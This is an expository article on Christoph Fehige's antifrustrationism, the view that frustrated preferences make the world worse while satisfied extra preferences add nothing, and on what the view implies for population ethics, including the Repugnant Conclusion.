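# Fehige's antifrustrationism: the view that only frustrated preferences count in population ethics

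## What antifrustrationism says and where it comes from

Antifrustrationism is the view in moral philosophy that an unfulfilled want makes the world worse, but that adding a new want and then fulfilling it makes the world no better. The German philosopher Christoph Fehige named the view and gave it its fullest defence. Philosophers debate it mostly in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that asks how many people there should be and how well off they should be.

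Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, starts by asking how having a satisfied preference compares with not having that preference at all. Having it could be better, worse, or just as good. Fehige also allows for a mixed answer, on which it depends on the case. For example, someone might think that a satisfied love of music is better than no love of music, but that a satisfied taste for gossip is no better than its absence.

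Fehige and Wessels (1998) give an example in *Preferences*, the collection that contains the paper. Popeye likes spinach and Mary does not. Other things being equal, the world is a little better if Popeye gets some, and no better if Mary does. Anyone who takes preferences seriously can accept this. But suppose an advertiser makes Mary want spinach and then supplies it. Is this better than if she had never wanted spinach and never had any?

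Fehige holds that having a satisfied preference and having no preference are equally good, and he calls this view "antifrustrationism". The rival view, that a satisfied preference is better than none, is called "orexigenicism", from the Greek for desire (the 1998 book spells it "orexigenecism"). Fewer people have defended the view that a satisfied preference is worse than none. The book's index lists "prophylacticism", with a pointer to it from the question whether preferences are painful. This is presumably the view that people do better to avoid having wants at all.

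### Preferences, satisfaction and frustration

In this debate, a preference is a person's wanting something to be the case. The word means the same as "desire" or "wish" and takes a single object, unlike in ordinary English, where one prefers bananas to apples. A preference is satisfied if what the person wants is the case and frustrated if it is not, regardless of what the person feels or knows. If a woman wants her long-lost brother to be alive and well, and he is, her preference is satisfied even if she never finds out.

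People also need not be aware of their preferences. Fehige counts the attitude a person would have towards something if she fully represented it to herself, that is, if she grasped what it would involve. Normally, only preferences for things wanted for their own sake count. If someone wants an aspirin only to get rid of a headache, and the headache goes away without one, she has lost nothing by not getting the aspirin.

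These definitions can account for pain and pleasure. Fehige and Wessels point out that a philosopher who builds a theory on preferences is free to stipulate that people prefer, other things being equal, to feel good. Pain then frustrates a preference. The same stipulation explains the disappointment of someone who gets a coveted job and is no happier than before. They have satisfied their wish for the job but not their wish to feel good.

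The phrase "other things being equal" in Fehige's question sets aside a new wish's effects on other wishes. In real life, Mary's new taste for spinach might relieve a dull diet and so help satisfy wishes she already had. An antifrustrationist can welcome this as much as anyone. The question is whether satisfying the new wish adds anything apart from such effects.

Fehige also assumes that the value of a world depends only on the preferences in it and on their satisfaction and frustration. Many philosophers would reject this. Some think that a beautiful landscape makes the world better even if no sentient being ever sees it, and Kant thought that criminals ought to be punished even if this helped nobody. Fehige and Wessels write in the preface to the book that "in essence, morality is all about welfare, and welfare all about preferences", and add that some people now regard this view as unsound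 and old-fashioned.

Fehige assumes that only preferences matter. A critic who holds that new lives add beauty or knowledge to the world, and that these are good whether or not anyone wants them, rejects that assumption without addressing antifrustrationism itself. The orexigenicist is a more interesting opponent because she accepts the assumption but still thinks that a greater number of satisfied preferences is better.

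### The two rankings

An extra preference is one that would exist only if someone brought it about, either in an existing person or by creating a new person. The two views rank the possibilities as follows.

| | Antifrustrationism | Orexigenicism |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied extra preference | exactly as good as no preference | better than no preference |
| Frustrated extra preference | worse than no preference | worse than no preference |
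| Order, best first | satisfied = none > frustrated | satisfied > none > frustrated |

(Strictly, orexigenicism is only the claim in the first row. The rest of its column is what its defenders would normally add.)

Antifrustrationists and orexigenicists agree that it is better for an existing preference to be satisfied than frustrated, but they disagree about how good it is to have no preference at all. Orexigenicists rank having no preference between satisfaction and frustration, so they think a new preference can make things better or worse. Antifrustrationists think having no preference is just as good as having a satisfied one, so a new preference can make things worse but never better.

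Suppose preferences have strengths that can be added up. Let S be the total strength of the satisfied preferences in a world, F the total strength of the frustrated ones, and T = S + F the total strength of all of them. An orexigenicist who counts satisfaction as a plus and frustration as an equally large minus scores the world at S − F, which equals T − 2F. An antifrustrationist who adds up frustrations scores it at −F. As long as an action leaves T unchanged, both formulas rank all outcomes in the same order, because each score then depends only on F and falls as F rises. The formulas can rank outcomes differently only where an action changes which preferences exist.

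This is why someone could spend her life satisfying other people's wishes without finding out which of the two views she held. Fehige says that those who want to maximise preference satisfaction "should instead call themselves minimizers of preference frustration". Taking this advice would make a difference to what they should do only when the stock of preferences can change, but the difference would then be large.

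The sums are for illustration, and the ranking in the table does not require them. They assume that one person's preferences can be measured on the same scale as another's, which nobody has established. Fehige and Wessels themselves write that "we are still miles away" from showing how such numbers could be meaningfully compared between persons.

The obvious objection to the antifrustrationist ranking is that it counts a frustrated extra preference against a world but does not count a satisfied one in its favour. Fehige replies that what matters about a preference is that it not be frustrated, and that satisfying a preference and not having it avoid frustration equally well. An orexigenicist has to hold that satisfaction is worth having for some further reason. The central question in the dispute is whether there is such a reason, and the definitions do not settle it.

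### Why population ethics needs an answer

Fehige and Wessels note that the answer will shape one's position on "advertising, procreating, and the like". Procreation is the weightier case because a child starts with no wants and acquires thousands, more than any advertiser could create. The same question arises in debates about contraception, abortion, population policy and killing, since all of these affect which preferences will ever exist.

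The total view, a well-known position in population ethics, holds that the best population is the one with the largest sum of welfare, counting both goods and bads. If welfare depends on preferences, the total view includes the orexigenicist ranking, on which each new life with more satisfaction than frustration raises the sum. This adding implies that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one of excellent lives, which Parfit (1984) called the "Repugnant Conclusion" in *Reasons and Persons*. Many philosophers have looked for a way to avoid it. Antifrustrationists reject an early step in this reasoning, because they deny that the satisfactions in the additional lives add anything.

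Fehige sums up his position by saying that "we have obligations to make preferrers satisfied, but no obligations to make satisfied preferrers". This echoes a slogan of the philosopher Jan Narveson, who was in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. Fehige's neutrality is narrower than the slogan suggests, because it applies only to creating a person whose preferences are all satisfied, and no actual person is like that. His view therefore comes close to antinatalism, the view that it is wrong, or bad, to bring people into existence.

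### Singer's ledger and the Saarbrücken symposium

The central idea was in print well before Fehige's paper. In 1980 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart reviewed Peter Singer's *Practical Ethics* in the New York Review of Books. Singer had argued that animals without self-awareness are replaceable, meaning that creating one can make up for painlessly killing another. He argued that persons are not replaceable, because a person typically wants to go on living. Hart asked why, if other people's preferences can outweigh a person's wish to live, newly created preferences could not outweigh it too.

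Singer replied that August in a letter to the same paper. He argued that creating a preference puts a debit in a moral ledger, and that satisfying it afterwards "merely cancels out" the debit. If a wish has a strength of five, creating it enters minus five, and satisfying it brings the balance back to zero. If the wish goes unsatisfied, the minus five stays. In Hart's problem, killing a person who wants to live therefore leaves a debit that nobody can clear. A replacement, however contented, cannot make up for this loss, because they contribute zero at most.

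Singer's ledger yields the same ranking as antifrustrationism, but he introduced it to repair one argument about killing. Fehige turned the idea into a general claim about value and argued for it at length. In *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, McMahan (2025) calls the ledger view the "debit view of preferences" and argues that it is untenable for several reasons. He also observes that much of Singer's case that persons are not replaceable depends on it.

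Fehige's paper grew out of a conference in Saarbrücken and nearby Saarlouis in June 1992. Drafts circulated from that year on, and the essays came out in 1998 as *Preferences*, edited by Fehige and Ulla Wessels. Fehige had earned his doctorate in Münster and was by then an assistant professor at Leipzig. He has continued to work on the subject. His *Selected Publications* lists a chapter on desire-oriented theories of welfare, written with Wessels, in a 2026 Oxford handbook.

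The last part of the 1998 volume is a symposium on "possible preferences", meaning preferences that may or may not come to exist depending on what people do. Singer's chapter returns to the ledger and then compares life to a journey. Richard Hare, the Oxford moral philosopher, wrote on the preferences of possible people, and Wolfgang Lenzen on the question of who counts. Wessels's chapter on procreation also discusses orexigenicism. Jeff McMahan wrote on death and the ethics of killing, and Thomas Spitzley replied to him. Fehige's paper, which comes last, is the first full statement of antifrustrationism. It appeared alongside work by people who had thought about the same problem for years and disagreed about it.

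### Relatives of the view

Fehige mentions the Buddha, the Stoics, Schopenhauer and negative utilitarianism as related to antifrustrationism, but says that all of them "differ from antifrustrationism in important respects". Readers often mistake it for an older view. He doesn't trace the history or explain the differences there, but the main differences follow from antifrustrationism's ranking.

Negative utilitarianism is usually the view that we ought to minimise suffering. Suffering is an experience, but a preference can be frustrated without anyone experiencing it. If a man wants his manuscripts preserved after his death and his heirs burn them, his preference is frustrated but he does not suffer. Similarly, when someone who wants to live is killed painlessly, an antifrustrationist counts the frustrated wish to live as bad in itself, whereas a negative utilitarian concerned with suffering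 has to look for the harm elsewhere, for instance in the survivors' grief. Negative *preference* utilitarianism, the view that we ought to minimise frustrated preferences, is closer to antifrustrationism because it adopts Fehige's ranking and adds a rule of conduct.

Buddhist and Stoic teachers advise people to loosen the hold of desire, or to learn to want only what is within their power. An antifrustrationist may think this good advice for desires that will be frustrated, but she has no objection to desires that will be satisfied, and so no general reason to want less. Schopenhauer thought, as Fehige does, that satisfaction is nothing positive, but he thought so because he believed that all wanting springs from a lack and is therefore painful. This brings him closer to the view that having a satisfied desire is worse than having none. Fehige's claim that the two are equally good does not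 depend on wanting being unpleasant.

Fehige and Wessels also answer the old warning that pursuing satisfaction is hopeless because each granted wish makes room for another. They reply that people can to some extent shape their characters so that their wishes can be met. If people could not, they argue, this would be a fact about the human condition and no argument against the standard, just as one does not blame a metal detector for being silent if there is no metal.

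Antifrustrationism ranks outcomes, but getting from "this world is better than that one" to "you ought to bring it about" takes a further premise. Consequentialists add the simple premise that we ought always to bring about the best world we can. Others would set a threshold and treat anything above it as admirable but optional. One could accept Fehige's ranking and still hold that people have a right to do things that make the world somewhat worse, including having children. Fehige argues for the ranking in the first section of his paper and begins to turn it into moral principles only in the remaining six.

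## One added wish: the painted tree

The main argument for antifrustrationism begins with a person who already exists and gains one new wish. In their 2026 chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Normative Ethics*, Fehige and Wessels describe a man, Peter, who implants in a woman, Mara, the wish that a certain tree near the Sydney Opera House be purple. The tree is purple, and Mara never thinks of it. Most people will probably say that she is no better off than if Peter had left her alone, but an orexigenicist has to say that she is better off.

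The example isolates a satisfied wish from anything else that might benefit Mara. She would not have had the wish without Peter, so it is an extra preference. If she lives far from Sydney, the tree does not affect her health, her income or the view from her window. She never thinks about it, so it brings her neither enjoyment nor worry. Nor does the wish bring her something that might be good on other grounds, such as a friendship or an achievement. If the tree would have been purple anyway, the two worlds differ only in what Mara wants.

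On Fehige's definition, Mara can have this wish without ever thinking of it, just as a father wants his daughter to be safe even while he is busy with something else.

The case comes from the 1998 paper, where Fehige imagines that the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House is painted red and that a woman called Kate gets a pill that makes her wish it were red. The paper has other examples of the same kind. The index to the volume that Fehige and Wessels edited lists a satisfied extra preference for a red Ferrari, some "post-mortal foam rubber" and a comatose patient. Other index entries for the same pages suggest what each example was for. The Ferrari pages also deal with pleasure and with wishes about one's own wishes, and a Ferrari is something that people enjoy and may be glad to want. The foam rubber appears on a page about the wishes of the dead, so presumably someone acquires a wish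 about what happens to it after her death, when she can no longer enjoy anything. The patient appears under "unconscious preferrers", and presumably has wishes but no experiences. The tree case excludes experience too, but Kate is alive and awake, so nobody can reply that she is in no condition to benefit.

Klemens Kappel criticised the view before Fehige's paper was published. *Antifrustrationism*, a guide to the debate from the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk, lists his "On Frustrationism and Satisfactionism" (1996) among eight critiques. Fehige refers to Kappel on the last of the Ferrari pages, so their dispute probably concerned this part of the argument.

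### From one wish to all of them

The argument from the tree has six steps.

1. The world with Mara's wish and the world without it differ only in that wish and its satisfaction.
2. If a satisfied extra preference were always better than none, Mara would be better off with the wish.
3. She is not better off with it.
4. So a satisfied extra preference is not always better than none.
5. If only preferences matter, nothing relevant sets this wish apart from others, except perhaps its strength.
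6. So a satisfied extra preference is never better than none.

An orexigenicist could reject step 3 and say that Mara is better off by an amount too small to notice. But then it would follow that Peter could make her life very good by implanting a million such wishes, which is hard to believe. Step 5 is easier to attack, because the case may show only that satisfying trivial, implanted or unfelt wishes has no value.

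An orexigenicist who thinks that only preferences matter has a weak argument if she appeals to the wish's triviality. She can measure how important the tree's colour is to Mara only by how strongly Mara wants it purple, and Peter could make that wish as strong as he likes. If she answers that a tree's colour is unimportant however much anyone cares about it, she is using a standard of importance that does not come from preferences, and has given up the assumption she shared with Fehige.

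Peter's meddling may well distort our judgement, but Mara still seems no better off if she picks up the wish from a chance remark instead. The orexigenicist also cannot disregard every wish that other people have caused, since parents and teachers cause many of a child's wishes.

She might do better to count new wishes only if they fit what a person wants for their life as a whole. Parfit suggested something like this in *Reasons and Persons*. He imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a very strong desire for another dose every morning, with a lifetime's supply at hand. If we add up satisfied desires, the addict's life is excellent, yet hardly anyone would want it. Parfit thought it more plausible to go by people's "global" preferences, which are about whole lives or large parts of them. On this approach Mara gains nothing from the tree, but someone who wants a life full of music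 does gain from a new love of music. An antifrustrationist can agree about the music if the person already wanted such a life, so the two sides disagree only when the global wish is also new.

That leaves the suggestion that Mara gains nothing because she feels nothing. Fanciullo argues in *Desire, Aversion, and Welfare* that desires and aversions affect how well or badly off we are through the distinctive feelings they produce. If so, a wish that produces no feelings makes no difference to how well off we are, whether or not it comes true.

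If the tree is green, and would have been green anyway, Mara has a frustrated wish about a tree she never thinks of. Is she worse off than she would be without the wish?

| | Wish and purple tree, compared with no wish | Wish and green tree, compared with no wish |
|---|---|---|
| Orexigenicism | better | worse |
| Antifrustrationism | just as good | worse |
| Unfelt wishes do not count | just as good | just as good |

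Anyone who thinks the green tree makes no difference to Mara is in the bottom row, and their intuition about the purple tree doesn't support antifrustrationism. Many people probably think this. The tree case is therefore good evidence against orexigenicism in its general form but rather poor evidence for Fehige's alternative.

A wish that someone actually feels is a better test of the claim that frustration is bad. Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, compares two sunless days, one on which you do not care whether the sun is out and one on which you want it to be. The second seems worse for you, as antifrustrationists would expect. But if they use felt wishes to show that frustration is bad, they should also use them to test their claim that satisfaction adds nothing, and many felt wishes are pleasant.

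### Pleasure

Suppose Peter gives Mara a love of music. She listens every evening and is delighted. Now she does seem better off.

Fehige and Wessels hold that pleasure is a satisfied desire. Enjoying the music, for example, can be understood as wanting the experience for its own sake while having it. Mara's delight is then a satisfied preference, and antifrustrationism implies that it adds nothing if she had no earlier wish that it fulfils. But pain frustrates a wish not to feel it, so it counts in full even if that wish arose only with the pain.

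The conclusion about joy applies to fewer people than one might fear, because nearly everybody already wants to feel good, or at least better than they do. If Mara used to be a little bored in the evenings, the music satisfies a wish she already had, and both sides count this as a gain. Her joy is wholly extra only if she was perfectly content with her quiet evenings and began to want the music only when she got it. An antifrustrationist will then say that nothing was missing before, and that the music has added variety to Mara's life but no value.

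Some people find this plausible when they think of an untroubled afternoon in which they wanted nothing. Others will insist that the delightful evening is better for Mara than the contented one, even though she would never have missed the delight. The theory of pleasure cannot settle the matter, because an orexigenicist can accept it and argue that since delight is good and is a satisfied desire, some satisfied extra desires are good. Which way to argue depends on whether one is more confident in one's judgment about the tree or about the music, and it would be reasonable to be more confident about the music.

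### Modest lives

Imagine a woman who has only one wish in her life, and it comes true. Another woman has a thousand wishes that come true and one that does not. Antifrustrationism implies that the first woman has the better life.

This does not depend on adding up frustrations. If we add satisfied wishes to the first life one at a time until there are a thousand, the antifrustrationist ranking implies that each addition leaves the life exactly as good as it was. Adding the frustrated wish then makes it worse. The frustrated wish can be small, such as a wish for better weather on one particular Sunday, and the satisfied ones can include everything that people usually live for.

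The natural reply is that people have wishes about their own wishes. Most of us want to care about many things, not just one. The 1998 index has an entry for "orexigenic meta-preferences", which are presumably wishes of this sort. Suppose the first woman also wants, with a strength of ten, a wider range of interests. If she never gets it, her life contains a frustration of strength ten. The second woman's only frustration has a strength of one, so an antifrustrationist who adds up frustrations will now prefer the second life.

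This reply can explain why antifrustrationists need not recommend narrow lives to people as they are. But if the first woman is happy to have only one wish, she has no frustrated wish for more, and her life still ranks higher. Peter could implant a wish for more wishes and then satisfy it, but another satisfied extra preference would add nothing.

Someone who has come to love opera is usually glad that she did, but for an antifrustrationist her gladness is not a reason to have introduced her to it either. It came with the new love, so it gives only a reason not to take opera away from her. And a person who does not yet exist has no wishes about which wishes to have.

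### Deleting a wish

If having a satisfied wish and having no wish are equally good, then removing a person's wish seems to help them as much as granting it. Mara wants the tree to be purple, but it is green. Peter can paint the tree or give her a pill that removes her wish. The pill looks sinister in less innocent cases, such as a prisoner's wish for freedom.

Part of this problem arises for other theories too. *Change Your Desires to Fit the World or Change the World* discusses Faith, who can either become an astronaut or become a pilot and take a pill that makes her want to be one. If what is good for Faith is getting what she wants while she still wants it, she does equally well either way, because in each future she is doing what she wants. Orexigenicists who accept this theory have to accept the result, since the pill replaces one satisfied desire with another. They have an advantage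 over antifrustrationists only when a pill removes a wish without replacing it. In that case they can say, as antifrustrationists cannot, that granting the wish would have been better.

Much depends on whether a wish still counts once it has gone. Suppose that on Monday Mara wants the tree to be purple on Friday, and on Wednesday Peter deletes the wish. On Friday the tree is green. Monday's wish is still part of the world's history, and the world has not turned out as Mara then wanted. Antifrustrationists cannot easily disregard that wish, because they want to say that killing someone in her sleep frustrates her wish to live, even though, once dead, she no longer has that wish either.

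So deleting a wish is as good as granting it only if the wish is about the time during which the person has it, as cravings often are. A smoker who wants a cigarette now, and only while the craving lasts, might be just as happy to lose the craving as to smoke, so the antifrustrationist's verdict seems right in this case.

Wishes about wishes help again with the more troubling examples. A widow may long for her husband yet refuse a pill that would end the longing, because she wants to go on loving him. The pill would frustrate that wish. Even if the pill also removed that wish, she would still have had it before she took the pill.

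Depression is harder to deal with, because it can take away people's desires without anyone choosing this. In *Depression and the Problem of Absent Desires*, Tully considers several versions of the desire theory of well-being and finds none acceptable in light of it. The problem is especially awkward for antifrustrationists, who do not count the disappearance of satisfied desires as a loss in itself. They can point out that depressed people usually suffer, and that many wish they could care about things again. But if someone were so apathetic that she neither suffered nor wished for anything, antifrustrationists could appeal only to what she had wanted for herself before she fell ill. If she had always been that apathetic, their view would imply that nothing was wrong with her life.

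### Missing what one wants and getting what one hates

The replies so far assume that it is bad not to get what one wants. Some philosophers of well-being deny this and think the basic bad is getting something one is averse to. Heathwood tentatively agrees, and so does Mathison (2018), who argues in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being* that an account of what makes us badly off does not simply follow from an account of what makes us well off.

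The dispute begins with the philosopher Shelly Kagan's objection that when I want something and do not get it, I only miss an improvement in my life. This is the absence of a good, like having no pleasure, which is different from being in pain. Kagan argues that a theory of welfare also needs "robust" bads, which make a life worse than neutral. Heathwood uses the sunless days to answer him. A sunless day is neutral for me if I do not care about the weather but worse than neutral if I want sun, so the second day must contain something robustly bad.

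Antifrustrationists can welcome this answer, and they need it more than most. They deny that having a satisfied desire is better than having no desire, so they cannot explain why frustration is bad by appealing to the loss of a positive good.

Heathwood doubts, however, that the robust bad on the second day is the frustrated desire. One may also be averse to the gloomy weather, and perhaps the harm is in getting what one is averse to. Heathwood supports this view by arguing that the bad should be the opposite of the good. Aversion is the opposite of desire, but the mere absence of a thing is not the opposite of its presence. So if it is good to get what one desires, it is natural to think it bad to get what one is averse to.

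Wayne Sumner's example of the wine drinker also makes the view attractive. She is enjoying a decent red wine but wishes it were a certain finer one. Sumner thinks she merely lacks something good, and that her life is not going badly in this respect. Heathwood replies that if she had no wine, it would be worse for her to want the fine wine than not to want it.

If an antifrustrationist adopted the aversion view and changed nothing else, frustrated desires would no longer count against a world, and satisfied desires would still not count in its favour. Popeye's liking for spinach would give nobody a reason to feed him unless he was also averse to going without. This would contradict the one point on which everybody in the debate agreed. The antifrustrationist could restore the reason by counting satisfied desires as good in themselves, but would then find it hard to avoid orexigenicism.

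She might say instead that wanting spinach and being averse to going without it are the same attitude. Heathwood calls this the deflationary view and rejects it. If it is right, the aversion view changes only the wording of antifrustrationism. Otherwise, an antifrustrationist could still choose to count only aversions. Her theory would be milder than Fehige's, because a life could contain many unfulfilled wishes, like the one for the finer wine, without being worse for them. But it would need its own arguments, since the aversion view as Heathwood states it assumes that satisfying desires is good.

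### Reasons that depend on having the wish

Another argument for antifrustrationism relies on the idea that some reasons are conditional, rather than on intuitions about trees. The philosopher Johann Frick has developed this idea. If you have made a promise, you have a reason to keep it, but no reason to make extra promises just so that you can keep them. Wishes may be similar. If Mara wants the tree to be purple, that is a reason for it to be purple, but not a reason to cause her to have the wish.

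To get from here to a ranking, consider three options that are otherwise alike.

- A: Mara has the wish, and the tree is purple.
- B: Mara has the wish, and the tree is green.
- C: Mara does not have the wish.

If all three are available, it is wrong to choose B, because in B Mara has a wish that choosing A would have satisfied. Nothing counts against A, or against C, since in C there is no wish that could give us a reason against it. So only A and C are permissible. If permissible options are better than impermissible ones, and how two options compare does not depend on what else is available, then C is better than B even when A is unavailable. If we also treat A and C as equally good, we get the antifrustrationist ranking.

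The argument needs the extra premise about availability, which philosophers and economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If B and C are the only options, the conditional reason gives us no basis for choosing between them, since B was wrong only because A was available. But an antifrustrationist needs the claim that C is better than B to say that creating a wish nobody can satisfy is bad. Someone who believes in conditional reasons can consistently reject the premise, since she may think that what is wrong with an option often depends on what one could have done instead.

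We can reach the same result more quickly by taking the aim to be the truth of a conditional, "if Mara wants the tree purple, then it is purple." *Against Conditional Beneficence* points out that "if p then q" is logically equivalent to "not both p and not-q", so this kind of aim is purely negative. C achieves it and B does not, whether or not A is available. But anyone who adopts this aim for wishes has already accepted that wishes matter only as possible frustrations, so the aim cannot independently support that claim.

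Promises do fit the pattern. Breaking a promise is worse than never making it, and making and keeping an extra promise is no better than not making it. But it is doubtful that wishes are enough like promises for the same to be true of them, because people are often relieved to be released from a promise, while few would be relieved to stop loving music.

A and C may both be permissible without being equally good. Handfield (2011), in *Absent Desires*, argues that having a satisfied desire and not having the desire at all are incommensurate, meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. Suppose we add to A a cup of tea that Mara wants in any case, and give her no tea in C. If A and C were exactly equal before, A with the tea must be better than C. If they were incommensurate, A with the tea might still not be better.

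John Broome worries that this loose kind of neutrality is "greedy". If adding something makes things neither better nor worse, it may offset a loss that comes with it, so that the two together are not worse than before. Handfield argues that his own view avoids this problem. If he is right, someone can agree that Mara is neither better nor worse off for wanting the purple tree and still deny that she is exactly as well off as she was without the wish.

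## Comparing populations: the Pareto principle and the Repugnant Conclusion

Mara existed before Peter gave her a wish, so we can ask whether she was better off with it. Population choices are harder because some of the people in one outcome do not exist in the other. Economists often compare outcomes by the Pareto principle, under which one outcome is better than another if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. When a couple is deciding whether to have a child, the principle seems not to apply, because in one of the outcomes there is no child for whom things could go better or worse.

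Fehige describes welfare using conditionals he calls "Good Sentences", which also cover people who never exist, as Arrhenius (2000) reports in his Uppsala doctoral dissertation, *Future Generations*. One example is "if Mara on Monday wants, with strength five, that the tree be purple, then the tree is purple". Only a frustrated wish makes such a conditional false, and people who never exist have no wishes, so every Good Sentence about them is true.

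Fehige holds that a person is better off in one world than in another if every Good Sentence true of her in the second is also true of her in the first, along with at least one more. This means that she has lost at least one frustration and gained no new ones. A child with an unmet wish is therefore worse off than if she had never existed, while a child whose wishes are all met is exactly as well off. This lets the Pareto principle cover everyone who could exist.

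The conditionals are trivially true of someone who never exists, but they do not by themselves show that she is as well off as someone whose wishes have all come true. That further claim is antifrustrationism applied to a whole life. Some philosophers deny that existence and non-existence can be compared in value for a person, and they will reject this claim. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains, if they disregard the welfare of people who exist in only one outcome, they have to treat two populations with no members in common as equally good or incomparable, however different the lives are.

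### What anonymity adds

Suppose a woman is ill. If she conceives now, her child will have a permanent disability, but if she waits a few months, she will have a different, healthy child. Parfit used this case to show that we can think an outcome is worse even though it is worse for no one. Suppose the first child would have twenty frustrated wishes and the later child five. On Fehige's account of welfare, waiting is better for the first child, because he then never exists, but worse for the later child. The Pareto principle therefore does not rank the outcomes.

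Fehige removes this difficulty by appealing to anonymity, the ideal "that it must not matter who plays which part", which he calls universalizability. We may then pair people across the two worlds in any way that gives each person exactly one partner. Suppose we pair the child who has twenty frustrated wishes with the child who has five, and the nonexistent child in one world with the nonexistent child in the other. Waiting is then better for one pair and worse for neither. *Person-Affecting Paretian Egalitarianism with Variable Population Size* uses the same kind of test, based on whether any alternative "has a permutation that is Pareto superior".

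Arrhenius objects that Fehige's version of the Pareto principle is no longer the one economists know. The ordinary principle is attractive because it rests on unanimity. Since nobody loses, we need not ask whether one person's loss is larger than another's gain. Fehige's version requires us to say that one person is better off than another, though not by how much.

Good Sentences, as Fehige defined them, also cannot support such comparisons. Each names a particular person, so the truths about Mara are never among the truths about Kate. Arrhenius concludes that without a repair, Fehige has only restated the ordinary Pareto principle in terms of welfare. Arrhenius repairs the definition by replacing the name with a variable, so that "if x wants the tree purple, it is purple" can be true of both women. He also lets wishes at different times correspond, since otherwise we could not compare a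 life in which someone misses a chocolate muffin today with one in which she misses it tomorrow.

The repaired principle still leaves many comparisons undecided. If I want a muffin with strength ten, you want one with strength eleven, and neither of us gets one, the principle does not rank us, because our wishes are not the same. The same is true if I want tea, you want coffee, and we both go without. To compare most real lives, an antifrustrationist has to weigh frustrated wishes within a life, which goes beyond the Pareto principle.

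### Ten rich lives or a thousand meagre ones

Suppose that all preferences are equally strong, and compare two populations.

| | People | Satisfied, each | Frustrated, each | Satisfied minus frustrated, in total | Frustrated, in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 5 | 950 | 50 |
| Z | 1,000 | 6 | 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

On the total view, Z is better, with a total of 1,000 to A's 950. This is a small case of the Repugnant Conclusion, since the people in Z have barely more satisfaction than frustration. If we add up only frustrations, A is far better, with 50 to Z's 5,000.

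An antifrustrationist can conclude that A is better than Z without adding anything up across people. Suppose everyone's five frustrated wishes are for the same five things. We can pair the ten people in A with any ten people in Z. The two people in each pair are equally well off, because extra satisfied wishes count for nothing. Each of the other 990 people in Z has five frustrated wishes and is paired with someone who never exists in A and so has none. A is therefore better for 990 pairs and worse for none. If the people in A would not exist in Z, this argument needs anonymity, because each of them would have no frustrated wishes in Z and so would be better off there.

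Making Z larger only makes it worse, so no number of meagre lives can make it better than A. Arrhenius agrees that Fehige's principle avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

Fehige avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because he claims that nobody can be better off than a person who never exists. The Pareto principle and anonymity are not enough without this claim. An orexigenicist could accept both principles but score a life by its satisfied wishes minus its frustrated ones, with zero for never existing. Ten people would then be better off in A, where they score 95 rather than 1, and 990 would be better off in Z, where they score 1 rather than 0. She could not rank A and Z without weighing the gains against the losses. *Narrowly person-affecting axiology* (Adler 2024) develops a ranking that satisfies both principles and weighs people's gains and losses, and this ranking leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

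### Parfit's route from A to Z

Parfit showed that we can reach the Repugnant Conclusion without assuming that more total welfare is better. In his Mere Addition Paradox, we start with population A and add an equally large group of people whose lives are somewhat less good but still worth living. The result, A+, seems no worse than A, because the addition harms nobody and the new people have worthwhile lives. We then equalize welfare to get B, where everyone is slightly above the average in A+ but below the level in A. B seems better than A+, since it is more equal and has a higher average. If all these populations are comparable, it follows that B is better than A. Repeating the two steps leads to Z.

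For example, A+ might consist of the ten people of A and ten more who each have 60 satisfied and 15 frustrated wishes. B might consist of twenty people who each have 85 satisfied and 9 frustrated wishes.

Antifrustrationists reject the move from A to A+. A+ is worse because the ten original people are unaffected, while the newcomers have frustrated wishes that they would not have had if they had never existed. Antifrustrationists can accept the move from A+ to B, at least if they add up frustrations, because the total falls from 200 to 180. But by this measure B is still much worse than A, where the total is 50.

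The argument also applies when the newcomers benefit the people who already exist. Suppose each of the original ten now has only four frustrated wishes. This is no longer mere addition, and the Pareto principle alone cannot rank the two populations, since some people gain. Anonymity lets us rank them by pairing different people. We can pair the original ten as they are in A, with five frustrations each, with the newcomers, who have fifteen each. We can then pair the ten who never exist in A, and so have no frustrations, with the original ten as they now are. A is better in every pair, provided that the wishes match in kind. Many people will find this harder to accept than the verdict on mere addition, because the original ten gain and the newcomers, who get most of what they want, might not regret having been born.

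### Misery among the many

The Very Repugnant Conclusion adds terrible lives to the large population. As Knutsson (2024) formulates it, it is the claim that for any population of excellent lives and any number of terrible lives, those terrible lives together with enough lives barely worth living would be better than the population of excellent lives.

The total view implies this too. Ten people with 100 frustrated wishes each and no satisfied ones contribute −1,000. With 2,000 people like those in Z added, the sum is again 1,000, which is more than A's 950. Antifrustrationism ranks A higher, since A contains 50 frustrations and the larger population contains 11,000. The Pareto principle with anonymity is enough for this ranking here as well, because the people in A can be paired with ten of the 2,000, and everyone left over would have been better off never existing. Fehige discussed the case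 in 1998, on the same pages as Parfit's paradox.

On the total view, the barely good lives can be what the Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, calls "rollercoaster lives", in which bliss narrowly outweighs unbearable suffering. A life with 6 satisfied and 5 frustrated wishes scores one, and so does a life with 5,001 satisfied and 5,000 frustrated. Antifrustrationists who add up frustrations regard the second life as a thousand times as bad. Even someone who thinks satisfaction is good might feel that the total view misses something by treating the two lives alike.

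### Ten wretched lives or ten thousand good ones

The verdicts so far favour antifrustrationism, but adding up frustrations gives a terrible result in some cases. Population C has ten people, each with 100 frustrated wishes and no satisfied ones. Population D has 10,000 people, each with 1,000 satisfied wishes and one frustrated wish. C contains 1,000 frustrations and D contains 10,000, so anyone who wants to minimise total frustration must prefer C.

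This has the same structure as the Repugnant Conclusion, except that many small bads, rather than many small goods, outweigh a few large ones. However badly off the people in C are, a large enough D will be worse. An antifrustrationist who dislikes the total view because it adds up small things across huge numbers of people has the same reason to dislike this result.

An antifrustrationist can avoid the result by accepting only the Pareto principle. Ten people are worse off in C, where they each have 100 frustrations instead of one, and 9,990 are better off there because they never exist. However people are paired across the two populations, some are worse off in C and others in D, so the principle does not rank them. But then she also cannot say that D is better than C, which most people would think obvious.

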